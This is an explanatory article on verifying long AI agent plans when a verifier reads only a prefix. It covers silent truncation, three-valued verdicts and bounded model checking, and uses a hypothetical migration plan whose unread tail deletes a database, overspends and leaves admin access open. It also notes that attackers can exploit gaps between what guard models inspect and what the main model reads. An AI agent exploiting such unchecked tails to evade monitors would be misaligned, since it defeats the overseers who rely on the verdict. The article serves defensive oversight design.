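# Verifying Long Agent Plans When the Verifier Cannot Read All of Them

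## Long plans, limited verifiers and the part left unchecked

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, querying databases or placing orders. Many agents first write a plan, which is the sequence of actions they propose to take. A trace is the record of what the agent did, including its actions, the output of its tools and the messages it wrote. A verifier is any program or model that checks a plan or a trace against stated rules or goals. It returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, so that whoever acts on the verdict doesn't need to read the plan again.

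Every verifier can check only a limited amount, and a plan can exceed that limit. Some verifiers then make a silent partial check, in which they judge only the first part and return the same "pass" they would return for a plan they had read to the end. The unread steps are the unverified tail, and the person or program that receives the verdict has no sign that they exist.

### Checking a plan and checking a trace

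The timing of a check determines what it can prevent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents, distinguishes checks made before, during and after execution. Before execution, a verifier can check the complete plan, if one exists by then, and reject it before the agent acts. During execution, it checks each action just before the agent takes it. This suits agents that choose each step based on the last result, but the verifier cannot check actions that the agent has not generated yet. After execution, it can audit the whole trace but can no longer prevent any of the actions.

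The plan and the trace also contain different information. A plan can list a restore test, but only the trace shows whether the test ran and what its result was.

In the survey's notation, a plan is π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), where each aᵢ is one action, and a rule is a formula φ. Verifying the plan means determining whether the full sequence, from a₁ to aₙ, satisfies the formula, written π ⊨ φ. Most such formulas come from temporal logic, a language for rules about order and time. One of the survey's examples is G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), where G means "at every point". This rule forbids access to data at any point where the agent has not authenticated itself.

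### What limits each kind of verifier

The simplest verifier is a rule-based program, ordinary code that compares each action with a list of written rules. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec, a small language for writing such rules, needs milliseconds per rule. The work per action stays the same however long the plan is. But someone has to state each rule in a form that code can test, and translation from ordinary language is unreliable. On one benchmark that the survey cites, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language with correct syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of the results had the same meaning as the original.

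A model checker, a more ambitious tool, builds a model of the states that an agent and its surroundings could reach (logged in or not, backup present or missing, budget exceeded or not) and searches them for a violation. If the search finishes without finding one, the rule holds for everything in the model. The number of states limits what a model checker can handle.

The other two kinds are language models, and their limits are measured in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Small classifiers have short context windows. Meta's *Prompt Guard*, which scores text for attempts to override an AI system's instructions, has a window of 512 tokens, and Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning all of them. A plan of 180,000 tokens would require 352 segments.

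A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the plan, the rules and a request for a verdict. It can apply plain-language rules that no one has formalised, but its "pass" is not a mathematical proof. Its context window can be very large. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for the company's flagship model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's page *Claude Opus 5* lists a million for that model.

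So a plan that is too long for one judge may fit easily into another, and the practical limit is often the verification budget, meaning the tokens, time, money or computed states available for checking one plan. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for the entire request once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. Reading a 180,000-token plan once costs $1.80, and filling the input limit costs about $18. When the developer Simon Willison compared prices in March 2026, Google had a similar threshold of 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic had just dropped its premium for long prompts. On OpenAI's lowest usage tier, a single prompt of maximum length also uses nearly the whole allowance of a million tokens per minute.

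Repeated reading adds more to the cost than length does. If a judge rereads the whole growing record after each of 120 steps, at 1,500 tokens a step, it processes 10.9 million tokens. That costs about $109 at OpenAI's ordinary rate, or roughly $13 if text already processed is cached and billed at a tenth of the price. Reading the whole history also slows the judge. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that go astray in the middle of a run, a judge's response time rose from 510 to 850 milliseconds when it received the full history, even though the runs had at most 20 steps.

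### How long plans are, and how the cost of checking grows

Dantas and colleagues put existing formally verified systems at 5 to 30 actions per plan, compared with more than 100 for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs, and more than 500 for autonomous research assistants. They give no source for the last two figures, so it is safer to treat them as orders of magnitude. None of the 38 studies in their survey shows model checking at the scale of SWE-bench. This doesn't rule out such work elsewhere, since the team later repeated its search and found ten relevant papers that the first round had missed.

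For rule-based monitors, the lower range of "5 to 30" probably reflects the tasks researchers have tried rather than an upper limit. AgentSpec, one of the references behind that range, does an amount of work per action that does not grow with the plan. Model checkers do face a real obstacle, and the survey's section on cost explains where it comes from.

The standard method for checking a temporal rule on a single agent takes |M| · 2^O(|φ|) time, where |M| is the number of states and transitions in the model and |φ| is the length of the rule. Rules are usually short, which keeps the second factor manageable, but |M| can grow quickly with the length of the plan. If each step can turn out in two ways, and every combination of outcomes leaves the world in a different state, then 10 steps lead to about a thousand possible end states, 30 steps to about a billion, and 120 steps to more than 10³⁶.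 Combinations that lead to the same state merge, so a real model can be much smaller, but Dantas and colleagues treat exponential growth as the general case. For an agent that can write anything at each step, they count one branch for every token in the language model's vocabulary, or around 100,000.

Verification becomes even harder when several agents work together. Checking one agent's model takes time polynomial in its size. When a verifier has to compose several agents' models into one, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete in the size of the parts, and no efficient general method is known for solving it. A long plan shared by several agents is therefore hard to verify both because of its length and because the agents' models have to be composed.

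The one exception to the small numbers is AgentProof, a tool that checks workflow graphs (diagrams of which step may follow which). It handled graphs of 5,000 nodes in under a second. Its computation grows only in proportion to the size of the graph times the size of the automaton that encodes the rule. This works because the developer draws the graph before the agent starts, so AgentProof cannot check a plan that an agent makes up as it goes. The only evidence is one preprint with 18 workflows, which the survey gives its lowest grade for certainty.

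AgentProof does suggest how to read the argument about computation, though. A plan already written as a fixed list of steps is a single path, so a program can check a temporal rule in one pass, and 120 steps take little computation. The computation can explode when someone wants to cover everything the agent might do or every way the steps might turn out. For a fixed list, the hard part is converting each step from prose into facts that a program can evaluate, which is where the translation errors arise. That difficulty is also a reason to use a language-model judge, which can read the prose directly but has a limited context window.

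The amount of text depends on the length of each action as well as the number of actions. At 1,500 tokens per action, 100 actions make 150,000 tokens and 500 make 750,000, which would fit in the largest current context windows but is almost four times the size of a 200,000-token window. In *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens*, the German edition of Anthropic's announcement of million-token windows, a customer reports that the company's coding agent can use more than 100,000 tokens just searching logs, databases and source code. The same announcement presents the larger window as room for the entire trace of a long-running agent. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) still describes context windows as a significant obstacle to evaluating long traces.

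Figures on run length in late 2026 are scarce and mostly indirect. APIYI, which resells access to models, relays OpenAI's report that average completion time on complex tasks fell from about 75 minutes to 40 with GPT-6 Astra, which also used roughly 70% fewer tokens per task than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This report is second-hand, and an average doesn't show how long the longest runs are. It is still some evidence against assuming that traces only get longer, at least for the same task.

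### How the tail comes about

A series of steps that each look like routine engineering can leave a third of a plan unchecked without anyone deciding to skip it.

The plan often starts as structured data, such as a list of tool calls with their parameters. Code turns this list into text and joins it to the rules and the instructions for the judge. A tokenizer then converts the text into a sequence of tokens, which may be longer than the model accepts. A common response is truncation, which means cutting the sequence to a maximum length.

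In the software library Transformers, a developer can turn on truncation with one argument. By default the library cuts nothing, according to Hugging Face's *Padding and truncation*, an older page of its documentation. Setting `truncation=True` shortens text that is too long, either to a length the developer chooses or to the longest input the model can accept. The page says that truncating to the model's maximum works pretty well in most cases, which is probably true for sorting product reviews. A single call can tokenize, pad and truncate text, and Hugging Face's *Putting it all together* describes the result as ready to pass through the model. A developer can also truncate text without a library, using one line of code that keeps a set number of characters from the start of a string.

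The judge might then receive only steps 1 to 80 of a plan, along with the question of whether the plan obeys the rules. Unless the text mentions the total number of steps, nothing in the judge's input shows that there was a step 81. It evaluates the steps it has and answers "pass". The calling program finds "pass" in the reply and lets the agent go ahead, without any component having crashed or reported an error.

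The missing part can also be the beginning or middle of the input. According to FAUN.dev's course page *Silent Truncation*, Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, drops the oldest messages when a prompt is too long. It gives no error and records the loss only in a log line that appears in debugging mode. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes a setting that ranks pieces of the supplied documents by relevance and drops the least relevant until the rest fits, so the gaps can fall anywhere. Cohere's service never drops the last few messages of the conversation, and it returns an error if those alone are too long.

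A system can also flag the text it cuts. *StopLoss* (2026) describes a small model that watches an agent's most recent steps and predicts failure. Its code trims each action to 700 characters and each observation to 900. If the result still exceeds 1,600 tokens, the code removes text from the middle and marks the gap. The programs that train and score the model reject any input that is still too long instead of cutting it again. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that can act in a software environment, attaches a warning when the text outline of a screen is incomplete. The judge's instructions state that only the first part is visible and require the judge to fetch the rest instead of making assumptions about it.

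### A database migration in 120 steps

An agent writes a plan to move a company's records from an old database to a new one. The plan has 120 steps of 1,500 tokens each, or 180,000 tokens in total. The verifier can read at most 120,000 tokens of the plan, so it reads steps 1 to 80. Steps 81 to 120 are the unverified tail. The example is the same whether the limit comes from the model's context window or the operator's budget.

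The company has set three rules.

1. The agent may delete the old database only after a successful restore test, a trial in which it loads the backup and confirms that the data is intact. Step 95 deletes the old database. No step in the plan runs a restore test.
2. Spending must stay within $500. The plan contains ten purchases of $60 each, which comes to $600. Three of them fall in steps 1 to 40, three in steps 41 to 80 and four in steps 81 to 120.
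3. The agent must revoke any temporary admin access by the end of the plan. Step 60 grants such access, and no later step revokes it.

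## What checking the first part can and cannot establish

When the verifier in the migration example stops after step 80, it has read a prefix, the first part of a longer sequence. Its conclusion about a rule has to hold however the plan continues. The plan fails if every possible continuation breaks the rule, and passes if every possible continuation satisfies it. If some continuations satisfy the rule and others break it, the verdict is inconclusive.

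Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, made this precise for runtime verification, which checks a single run of a program, either live or from a recording. Write u for the steps read so far, σ for a continuation and φ for the rule. The verdict on u is then

- pass, if uσ ⊨ φ for every σ;
- fail, if uσ ⊭ φ for every σ;
- inconclusive, otherwise.

A prefix that earns a "pass" is called a good prefix, and one that earns a "fail" is called a bad prefix. Later steps cannot change either label. A verifier that finds a violation at step 30 can therefore stop reading, and its "fail" is as reliable as one based on all 120 steps. Finding no violation in those 30 steps, however, is not enough for a "pass".

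Bauer and colleagues argue that a verifier with only two answers misleads its users. Their example comes from C++, where a program sets up its global objects in an undefined order before its main function begins. A thread that starts too early may rely on a lock that doesn't exist yet, so the rule is "no new thread until initialisation has finished". The program breaks this rule for good if a thread starts first, and satisfies it for good if initialisation finishes first. Until one of these happens, a monitor with only two values must still report "true" or "false", even though the run so far doesn't justify either.

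### Safety properties and goal properties

How much checking a prefix can establish depends on the kind of rule. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalises this by calling P a safety property if every execution that breaks P contains a point after which no continuation could satisfy P. A $500 spending limit is a safety property because once the agent has spent $540, later restraint cannot undo the violation.

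A verifier that reads only a prefix can therefore show that a plan violates a safety property, but it usually cannot show that the plan satisfies one, since the forbidden event may come at the next step. The exceptions are rules with a condition that lifts the prohibition, such as the company's rule on restore tests. If a plan ran the test at step 50 and stopped if the test failed, no later deletion could break the rule, so a verifier that had read only the first 80 steps would be justified in passing the plan on this rule.

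A goal property requires something good to happen at some point, as in "the plan takes a backup". A verifier that finds the backup at step 10 can pass the plan on this rule without reading further. If it reads the first 80 steps without finding one, it cannot fail the plan, because the backup might be at step 81. Goal properties are formally called liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one for which every partial execution, a finite sequence α, has a continuation β such that αβ satisfies the property.

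Some liveness properties require more than a single event, and a prefix cannot confirm those either. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is the leads-to property, in which every event of one type must eventually be followed by an event of another type. The company's rule that every grant of admin access must lead to a revocation is a leads-to property. In a system that runs forever, no prefix can establish whether the rule holds, because the agent can still revoke an open grant later and can make a new grant after any revocation.

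Rules that no prefix can settle are common. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 formulas from a widely used collection of specification patterns, and 43 of the monitors could never return anything but "inconclusive". This problem does not arise when a plan has a last step. If the plan ends at step 120, the agent has either revoked the access by then or left it open.

Many rules combine a prohibition with a goal. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, they take S, the smallest safety property that contains P, and L, which contains every execution except those that are in S but not in P. The executions in both S and L are then exactly those in P, and L is always a liveness property, by a short topological argument. A verifier can similarly split the rule "delete the old database, but only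 after a restore test" into the prohibition "no deletion before the test" and the goal "a deletion takes place". If a prefix contains the test but no deletion, no continuation can violate the prohibition, but the goal may still go unmet.

Bauer and colleagues find it partly right to treat a long clean record as confirmation for safety properties, since a run that never reaches a bad prefix satisfies the rule. But "never" covers the entire run, which for the migration means all 120 steps. For some other rules, even an endless clean record proves nothing. Their example is ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ Gp, where U means "until" and G means "at every point". A run in which only p holds forever satisfies this rule and a run in which only q holds forever breaks it, but the monitor returns "inconclusive" at every step of both.

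### The three rules after step 80

All three of the company's rules are still undecided when the verifier stops, because the rest of the plan could satisfy or break each one.

| Rule | What steps 1 to 80 contain | A tail that would satisfy it | A tail that would break it | Where the actual plan breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore test before deletion | No test, no deletion | A successful test, then the deletion | The deletion with no test | Step 95 |
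| Spending within $500 | Six purchases, $360 | At most two more $60 purchases | Three or more $60 purchases | The ninth purchase, in the tail |
| Admin access revoked by the end | A grant at step 60, no revocation | A revocation | No revocation | Step 120, the end of the plan |

The correct verdict on each of the three rules is "inconclusive". A verifier that can only answer "pass" or "fail" and searches for violations finds none in the first 80 steps, so it answers "pass", although the plan breaks all three rules. If it instead answered "fail" whenever it could not confirm a rule, it would reject this plan, but it would also reject any other plan of this length with a spending limit, including one whose last 40 steps spend nothing.

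An inconclusive verdict can be made more informative. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart splits it into "possibly satisfied" and "possibly violated", which gives four verdicts in all. The choice between these two depends on whether the rule would hold if the run ended at that point. After step 80, the restore and spending rules would be "possibly satisfied". The admin rule would be "possibly violated", because the agent still holds the access it received at step 60. This is a useful hint about one of the three problems, but the verifier would give the same hint for a plan that revoked the access at step 81, and it would give no warning about the deletion or the overspending.

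The migration verifier also differs from a monitor attached to a live system. A live monitor returns "inconclusive" because later events haven't happened yet, and it may keep running indefinitely without reaching a verdict. The last 40 steps of the migration plan already exist, so the plan already either obeys the rules or breaks them. Reading those steps would show which, but the verifier stops for good at step 80.

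### What "no violation within k steps" means

Researchers in model checking have long used checks that stop at a fixed depth. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced bounded model checking, in which a tool looks for a counterexample of a particular length k, meaning a run of that length that breaks the rule being checked. The tool does not explore every state the system could reach. It translates the search into a propositional formula that has a solution exactly when such a run exists, then passes the formula to a solver. If the solver finds no solution, no counterexample of length k exists, and the tool can increase k and try again.

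The introductory example from Biere and colleagues is a three-bit register that should be empty (all zeros) after three shifts. A design error makes each shift insert a 1 instead of a 0. With k = 2, the solver searches runs of three states and finds one in which all the bits are always 1 and the last state leads back to an earlier one. The loop makes this a counterexample because the system can repeat it forever without the register ever emptying. Without a loop, three non-empty states would not show whether the register empties at the fourth. Similarly, they note that checking a condition p in every state from s₀ to s_k does not establish that p always holds, because it might fail at s_{k+1}.

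"No violation within k steps" is an honest claim as long as the value of k is given with it. Biere and colleagues report their results this way. They wanted to prove that a circuit giving up to 15 users exclusive access to a shared resource eventually acknowledges every request. Because they had no limit on how long a counterexample might be, they reported that they could not verify the property completely and had shown only that no counterexamples of the chosen lengths, 5 and 10, existed. When they deliberately weakened the design, the solvers found a counterexample instantly.

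They did obtain a limit for another circuit, which rotates the contents of a set of registers. They proved that a run can take no more steps than there are registers before revisiting a state, so longer runs reach only states that shorter runs also reach.

Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, call a sufficient search limit a completeness threshold, a number CT such that if no run of length CT or less breaks the rule, no run of any length does. For a rule that forbids a certain state, CT can be the greatest distance from a starting state to any reachable state, measured along the shortest route. If every reachable state is within 12 steps of a starting state, a search to depth 12 covers them all. A rule that requires the system to reach a goal needs a larger threshold, the length of the longest path that repeats no state, because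 the system might take a long detour before reaching the goal or entering a loop that avoids it.

These thresholds can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Finding the smallest threshold is no easier than checking the rule, because it is zero if the rule holds and otherwise is the length of the shortest counterexample. According to Clarke and colleagues, a bounded check therefore ends in one of three ways: the tool finds an error, the computation becomes intractable, or k reaches a threshold computed in advance.

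For a fixed list of 120 arbitrary steps, the safe threshold is 120, since the first 80 steps place no limits on the rest. It could be lower if the verifier had some other guarantee about the last 40 steps. Suppose the system that runs the plan blocked all deletions and payments after step 80. The verifier could then confirm, without reading further, that the plan as executed follows the restore and spending rules. It still couldn't confirm the admin rule, which requires a revocation that the first 80 steps don't contain.

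Repetition early in a plan is limited evidence that the rest will go the same way, even when a migration copies one table after another with nearly identical steps. Bauer and colleagues make a similar point about runtime verification. An observed state usually includes only some of the system's variables, so seeing it twice doesn't show that the system is in a loop. In a plan, two $60 purchases can likewise look identical but leave different amounts in the budget.

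Software tools can detect when their own limit is too low. CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs, unrolls each loop a limited number of times. Diffblue's *CProver manual* warns that too low a limit can miss deeper bugs, and it describes "unwinding assertions", which check whether the limit was sufficient. According to Diffblue, a user who sets a loop limit without these checks gets a warning. Debian's manual page for CBMC lists unwinding assertions among the standard checks, which a user has to switch off explicitly. The equivalent check for a plan verifier is much simpler, since ordinary code can compare the number of the last step read with the number of steps in the plan.

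### The chance of finding one faulty step

A partial check may be worth running even when it proves nothing, because it can still find faults. Suppose a 120-step plan contains exactly one faulty step, which is equally likely to be at any position, and the verifier recognises the fault whenever it reads that step. Reading the first 80 steps finds the fault with probability 80/120, or 2/3. Reading 80 steps chosen at random has the same probability of finding it.

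The two methods can differ in their chance of finding the fault when some steps are more likely to contain it than others. Let pᵢ be the probability that the fault is at step i. The prefix check finds it with probability p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀. The random check includes each step with probability 2/3, so it finds the fault with probability 2/3 whatever the values of pᵢ. If the fault is after step 80, the prefix check cannot find it, but the random check still finds it with probability 2/3.

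More generally, if the fault has probability t of being in the tail, the prefix check finds it with probability 1 − t. This is better than random selection only when t is below one third. The prefix check finds the fault 80% of the time when t is 20% and half the time when t is 50%, compared with 67% for the random check in both cases. A second independent random selection raises the random check's chance to 8/9 but takes twice as much checking, while reading the same prefix again adds nothing under these assumptions.

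This comparison favours random selection partly because it assumes that a single step reveals the fault, which is not true of any of the three faults in the migration plan. A random selection may well include the deletion at step 95, but 80 steps cannot cover the 94 before it, so the verifier could not establish that no restore test came first. To prove the overspending, the verifier would need to see at least nine of the ten purchases, which happens in only about 9% of random selections. The prefix check also misses the violations, but it does establish that after step 80, $360 has been spent, no restore test has been run and admin access is still open. A later check could continue from those facts.

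### Whether late steps carry more risk

Assuming that faults are equally likely everywhere probably overstates the value of the prefix check. Actions that are hard to undo often come last because they depend on earlier preparation. A team deletes the old database after copying the data, deploys software after building it and pays a supplier after comparing offers. Cleanup, such as revoking temporary access, also belongs near the end. A verifier that reads the first two thirds of the steps may therefore cover much less than two thirds of the possible harm. This argument is based on how people usually order work, not on measurements of how often late steps go wrong.

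Errors can also build on earlier errors. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study verifiers that judge each step of a reasoning trace in light of the steps before it. In their model, the verifier accepts a trace only if it answers "yes" for every prefix, so eighty "yes" answers on a 120-step trace would not be enough. They argue that accepting an incorrect step can lead a system to build on the error and amplify it, whereas wrongly rejecting a correct step often does less harm because the system can try again. Their work is theoretical and doesn't test whether faults in agents' plans cluster near the end.

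Accumulating errors are also a reason to read the beginning first, since a prefix check may catch the early fault that causes a later one. In the model used by Balcan and colleagues, the verifier's answers have no guaranteed meaning after the first faulty step, so the goal is to find that step. Irreversible actions are a stronger reason than accumulating errors to worry about the tail, because a plan can be sound for 94 steps and still delete the only good copy of the data at step 95.

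Both arguments concern accidental faults. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can also exploit the gap between what a guard model inspects and what the main model reads.

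## The case for accepting a partial check

When the verifier stops at step 80 of the migration, the company can still let the agent go ahead. A system fails open if it lets an action proceed when it cannot complete a check, and fails closed if it blocks the action. Whether the system discloses the incomplete check is a separate choice. The company could let the migration run and record either that the verifier read 80 of 120 steps or just an ordinary "pass". Nearly all the good arguments for proceeding apply equally with or without the disclosure.

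### Why an operator might proceed

A partial check can catch a violation in the first 80 steps that a company would miss if it skipped the check because the verifier couldn't read the whole plan. A clean result also makes a fault less likely. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 long plans contain one serious fault, which the verifier finds two times in three, as in the earlier calculation. The partial check stops about 7 of the 10 faulty plans and passes the remaining 993 plans, of which about 3 are faulty. A partial pass therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 1% to about 0.3%.

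Refusing every plan that the verifier can't read in full would stop those last 3 faulty plans, but also 990 harmless ones. The 1% fault rate is invented. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a delay. A few deleted databases could easily outweigh several hundred delays, but for plans whose worst outcome is a badly formatted report, proceeding looks clearly right.

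Stopping causes more problems once the agent has started. If a monitor halts the migration after step 80, the company may have records spread over two databases, and the admin access from step 60 is still open. Someone has to finish the work or undo it by hand. Delaying a plan that has not started usually causes far fewer problems, so this argument is stronger for checks made during execution.

The verifier may also be only one safeguard among several, and a partial check is easier to accept if another safeguard covers the tail. The company could give the agent a payment card with a $500 limit, issue admin credentials that expire, and require a person to approve deletions. An error in the tail would then do much less damage. A second language model with the same context window, however, would leave the same 40 steps unread.

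A partial check can weaken another safeguard. Suppose a human reviewer catches 80% of faults and misses 20%. Adding a verifier that independently catches two thirds of faults reduces the share missed to about 7%, provided the reviewer stays as careful as before. If the reviewer relaxes after seeing "pass" and catches fewer than 40%, the share missed rises above 20%, which is worse than having no verifier. If the reviewer instead knows that the check stopped at step 80, they can start reading at step 81.

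Finally, operators may switch off a verifier that interrupts them too often. Bernstein, a program that coordinates AI agents, raises an alert when too large a share of recent tasks finished without any evidence of verification. The developers ask operators in the documentation not to panic or disable the alert, and recommend looking up the unverified tasks and spot-checking one. They evidently expect some operators to be tempted to disable it, though this doesn't show how many do. Unlike the other arguments, this one also gives some support for not reporting what went unchecked, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears on every plan. Bernstein deals with this by counting unverified tasks and alerting only when their share is too high, so work continues and operators can still see how much went unverified.

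### A plan verifier that never blocks

Zeph, an open-source AI agent, divides a goal into tasks. When a task finishes, Zeph's plan verifier uses a cheap language model to check whether the output satisfies the task's description. The model returns whether the task is complete, a list of gaps, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Zeph can create new tasks to fill gaps that the model rates critical or important, but only logs minor ones.

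Zeph's verifier is fail-open, according to comments in the source code of version 0.21.2. If the model call returns an error or takes too long, the verifier returns "complete" with no gaps and a confidence of 0.0. Zeph logs a warning each time. After three failures in a row, it instead logs an error with an instruction to check the configuration because all tasks will pass verification.

This design is reasonable for what the verifier does. The task has already finished by the time the check runs, and Zeph starts the tasks that depend on it without waiting for a verdict, so blocking on an error would not undo anything. If the verifier wrongly reports "complete", Zeph doesn't create a repair task. This reasoning does not apply to a verifier that decides whether an agent may delete a database.

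A caller can recognise a failed check by its score of 0.0, but has no similar way to recognise a check of shortened output. Once all the tasks have finished, Zeph can check their combined output against the original goal. According to the code comments, the calling code should first cut that output to the token budget. The model then judges the remaining text and reports its own confidence. The result has no field for how much of the output the model received, so the caller cannot tell from it whether the check covered all of the text or only two thirds.

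### Long texts and a small classifier

Users of a small classifier encountered the limits of this approach in 2024. The security company Protect AI had published a model, based on the language model DeBERTa, that labels whether text contains a prompt injection (an instruction planted to override an AI system's own). On the model's discussion page, gabrieleai reported in *Long text is systematically not detected* that the model missed injections in long texts. A maintainer said the context limit was one reason. He thought it was better to handle long text with different truncation techniques than to rely on a longer window, and pointed to LLM Guard, the company's library for scanning the inputs and outputs of language models.

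The context limit is probably not the whole explanation. The example that gabrieleai posted has about 290 words, or just under 400 tokens by the rule of thumb in Protect AI's *Token Limit Scanner*. The sample code in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, which describes the successor model, cuts text at 512 tokens. If the earlier model had the same limit, it received the entire example and still missed the instruction. One short instruction may not change the score of a long, otherwise harmless text much, so the classifier can miss it even when the whole text fits in the window.

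LLM Guard gave developers several ways to handle long text. According to Protect AI's *Changelog*, a release in November 2023 began cutting long prompts to the model's maximum length. A later release could classify each sentence separately, which was more accurate but slower, and in April 2024 the company added more of these "match types". The example in Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* uses the full match type, which treats the prompt as one text, but an accompanying note suggests that another type may work better for longer prompts. Sentence matching helps because most sentences fit into the model's window and an instruction is no longer surrounded by pages of harmless text. However, it can miss an instruction that only makes sense across two sentences.

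The library also had a way to refuse long prompts. Its token limit scanner counts the tokens in a prompt and flags the prompt if the count exceeds a limit that the developer sets. The scanner uses tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer, so a developer protecting the DeBERTa classifier would have to leave some margin for differences between tiktoken's count and DeBERTa's.

These options remain available, but nobody is improving them. Ben (2026), writing for a competing vendor, reports in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that the repository was archived on July 9, 2026. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, reports that Protect AI has also stopped maintaining the library's models. The package still installs, and an application that uses full matching will keep doing so until its developers change the setting.

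### Size limits in firewalls and virus scanners

Users of conventional security software face the same choice. A web application firewall inspects requests to a website for attacks, but the body of a request, which holds form data and uploaded files, can be larger than the firewall can inspect. According to AWS's *Body*, a page about Amazon's cloud firewall, the service hosting the website forwards only the part of the body within the limit to the firewall. The limit is 8 KB for some services and 16 KB by default for others. Operators can raise the 16 KB limit to as much as 64 KB, but AWS charges extra for inspecting the larger bodies.

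The operator chooses one of three settings for anything over the limit. AWS explains them using the example of a rule that checks a 9,000-byte body for a certain attack when the limit is 8,192 bytes.

- "Continue" inspects the first 8,192 bytes and leaves the other 808 uninspected.
- "Match" treats the request as containing the attack, whatever is in it, and takes the action that the rule prescribes.
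- "No match" treats the request as free of the attack, whatever is in it.

In a rule that blocks attacks, "Continue" accepts a partial check, "Match" blocks the request because of its size, and "No match" lets the request past that rule unchecked. AWS requires the operator to choose one of the three in the firewall's web console.

AWS also sells a ready-made set of rules. One of them limits the size of the request body, and AWS warns that it may block legitimate requests. Newer guidance describes a less drastic use, in which the rule labels a large request and lets it continue to later rules, which can act on the label.

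ModSecurity, an open-source firewall, refuses requests with oversized bodies by default. ModSecurity's *Have you ever wondered what exactly the request body limits mean* (2026) describes the two values of the setting that controls this. "Reject" ends the connection with status 413, the standard web code for an oversized request. "ProcessPartial" inspects the data up to the limit and ignores the rest. The recommended configuration allows 12.5 MB for the whole body and 128 KB for everything in it except uploaded files.

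The manual's reason for offering "ProcessPartial" is one of the better arguments for a partial check. Operators often run a new firewall in detection-only mode, where it should log suspicious requests without interfering with any. If it rejects large requests, it is no longer only observing. According to the manual, partial inspection is not ideal against evasion but is acceptable in some circumstances. As of February 2026, the setting covered only the limit on the whole body. Requests over the separate 128 KB limit still got a 413 error in detection-only mode, and the developers were discussing how to change this.

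The antivirus program ClamAV does less than a partial check on some files, because it skips any file above its maximum file size. A second limit caps the data it scans for each file, including the contents of archives. Danami's *Scanning Limits* lists a default of 400 MB for this cap and warns that setting it too high can severely damage the system, so the limit also protects the machine running the scanner. ClamAV can flag files that exceed its limits as "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded". A configuration file from ISTI-CNR, an Italian research institute, lists this alert as off by default, though the institute had turned it on.

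These products show that experienced developers regard a partial check as a legitimate option, but the products' defaults differ. By default, ModSecurity rejects the request, while ClamAV skips the file and raises no alert about its size.

### Keeping the head, the tail or both ends

An operator who accepts a partial check still has to decide which part the verifier reads. Truncation usually keeps the beginning of a text because, according to ApXML, a site with courses on machine learning, introductions and opening paragraphs tend to contain the most important information. That makes sense for articles, but the opening steps of a plan are often preparation. Keeping the end makes more sense for a conversation, where the latest messages usually matter most. PolicyLayer's *truncate_to_tokens* describes a tool that can keep the end and reports whether it cut anything. A third method keeps both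 ends and removes the middle, as StopLoss does with long records of an agent's recent steps.

With a budget of 80 steps, the three methods give the migration verifier different views of the same plan.

| Part kept | Steps unread | Restore test before deletion | Spending within $500 | Admin access revoked by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, steps 1 to 80 | 81 to 120 | Inconclusive: no deletion visible | Inconclusive: $360 visible | Inconclusive: grant visible, end of plan unread |
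| Tail, steps 41 to 120 | 1 to 40 | Inconclusive: deletion visible, but a test could be in the gap | Inconclusive: $420 visible | Fail: grant visible, no revocation after it |
| Both ends, 40 steps each | 41 to 80 | Inconclusive: deletion visible, but a test could be in the gap | Inconclusive: $420 visible | Inconclusive: the gap hides the grant |

Keeping the tail does best on this plan because it proves one of the three violations. Keeping the tail or both ends also shows the deletion at step 95, which might lead a careful verifier to look for the restore test. But the tail does best only because the agent receives its admin access at step 60. If the agent received it at step 30, keeping the head would show the grant, while keeping the tail or both ends would miss it.

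A verifier that reads only the tail also doesn't know how much the agent has already spent or which permissions it holds at step 41. A verifier that reads both ends has the same problem at step 81. Reading only the head avoids this because the verifier starts from a known state. All three methods leave 40 steps unread, and which steps are best to skip depends on where the fault is, which the operator doesn't know in advance.

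### A pass that could mean either

The main objection to a partial check is that a caller who receives "pass" cannot tell whether the verifier read 80 steps or all 120. In the invented example of 1,000 plans, about 0.3% of those that pass a partial check are faulty, while a full check by the same verifier would let no faulty plan through. A caller that receives only "pass" has no reason to ask for human approval before the unread steps, but it could do so if the verifier also reported that the check was partial.

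Defenders can reply that people can find out a check was partial even if the verdict doesn't mention it. The operator chose the setting, and anyone with the plan can compare its length with the verifier's limit. This is a fair answer when one team runs both the agent and the verifier and chose the setting deliberately, as AWS's console requires. It is much weaker when a library applied the limit by default, or when another team receives the verdict and is reassured by the absence of a warning.

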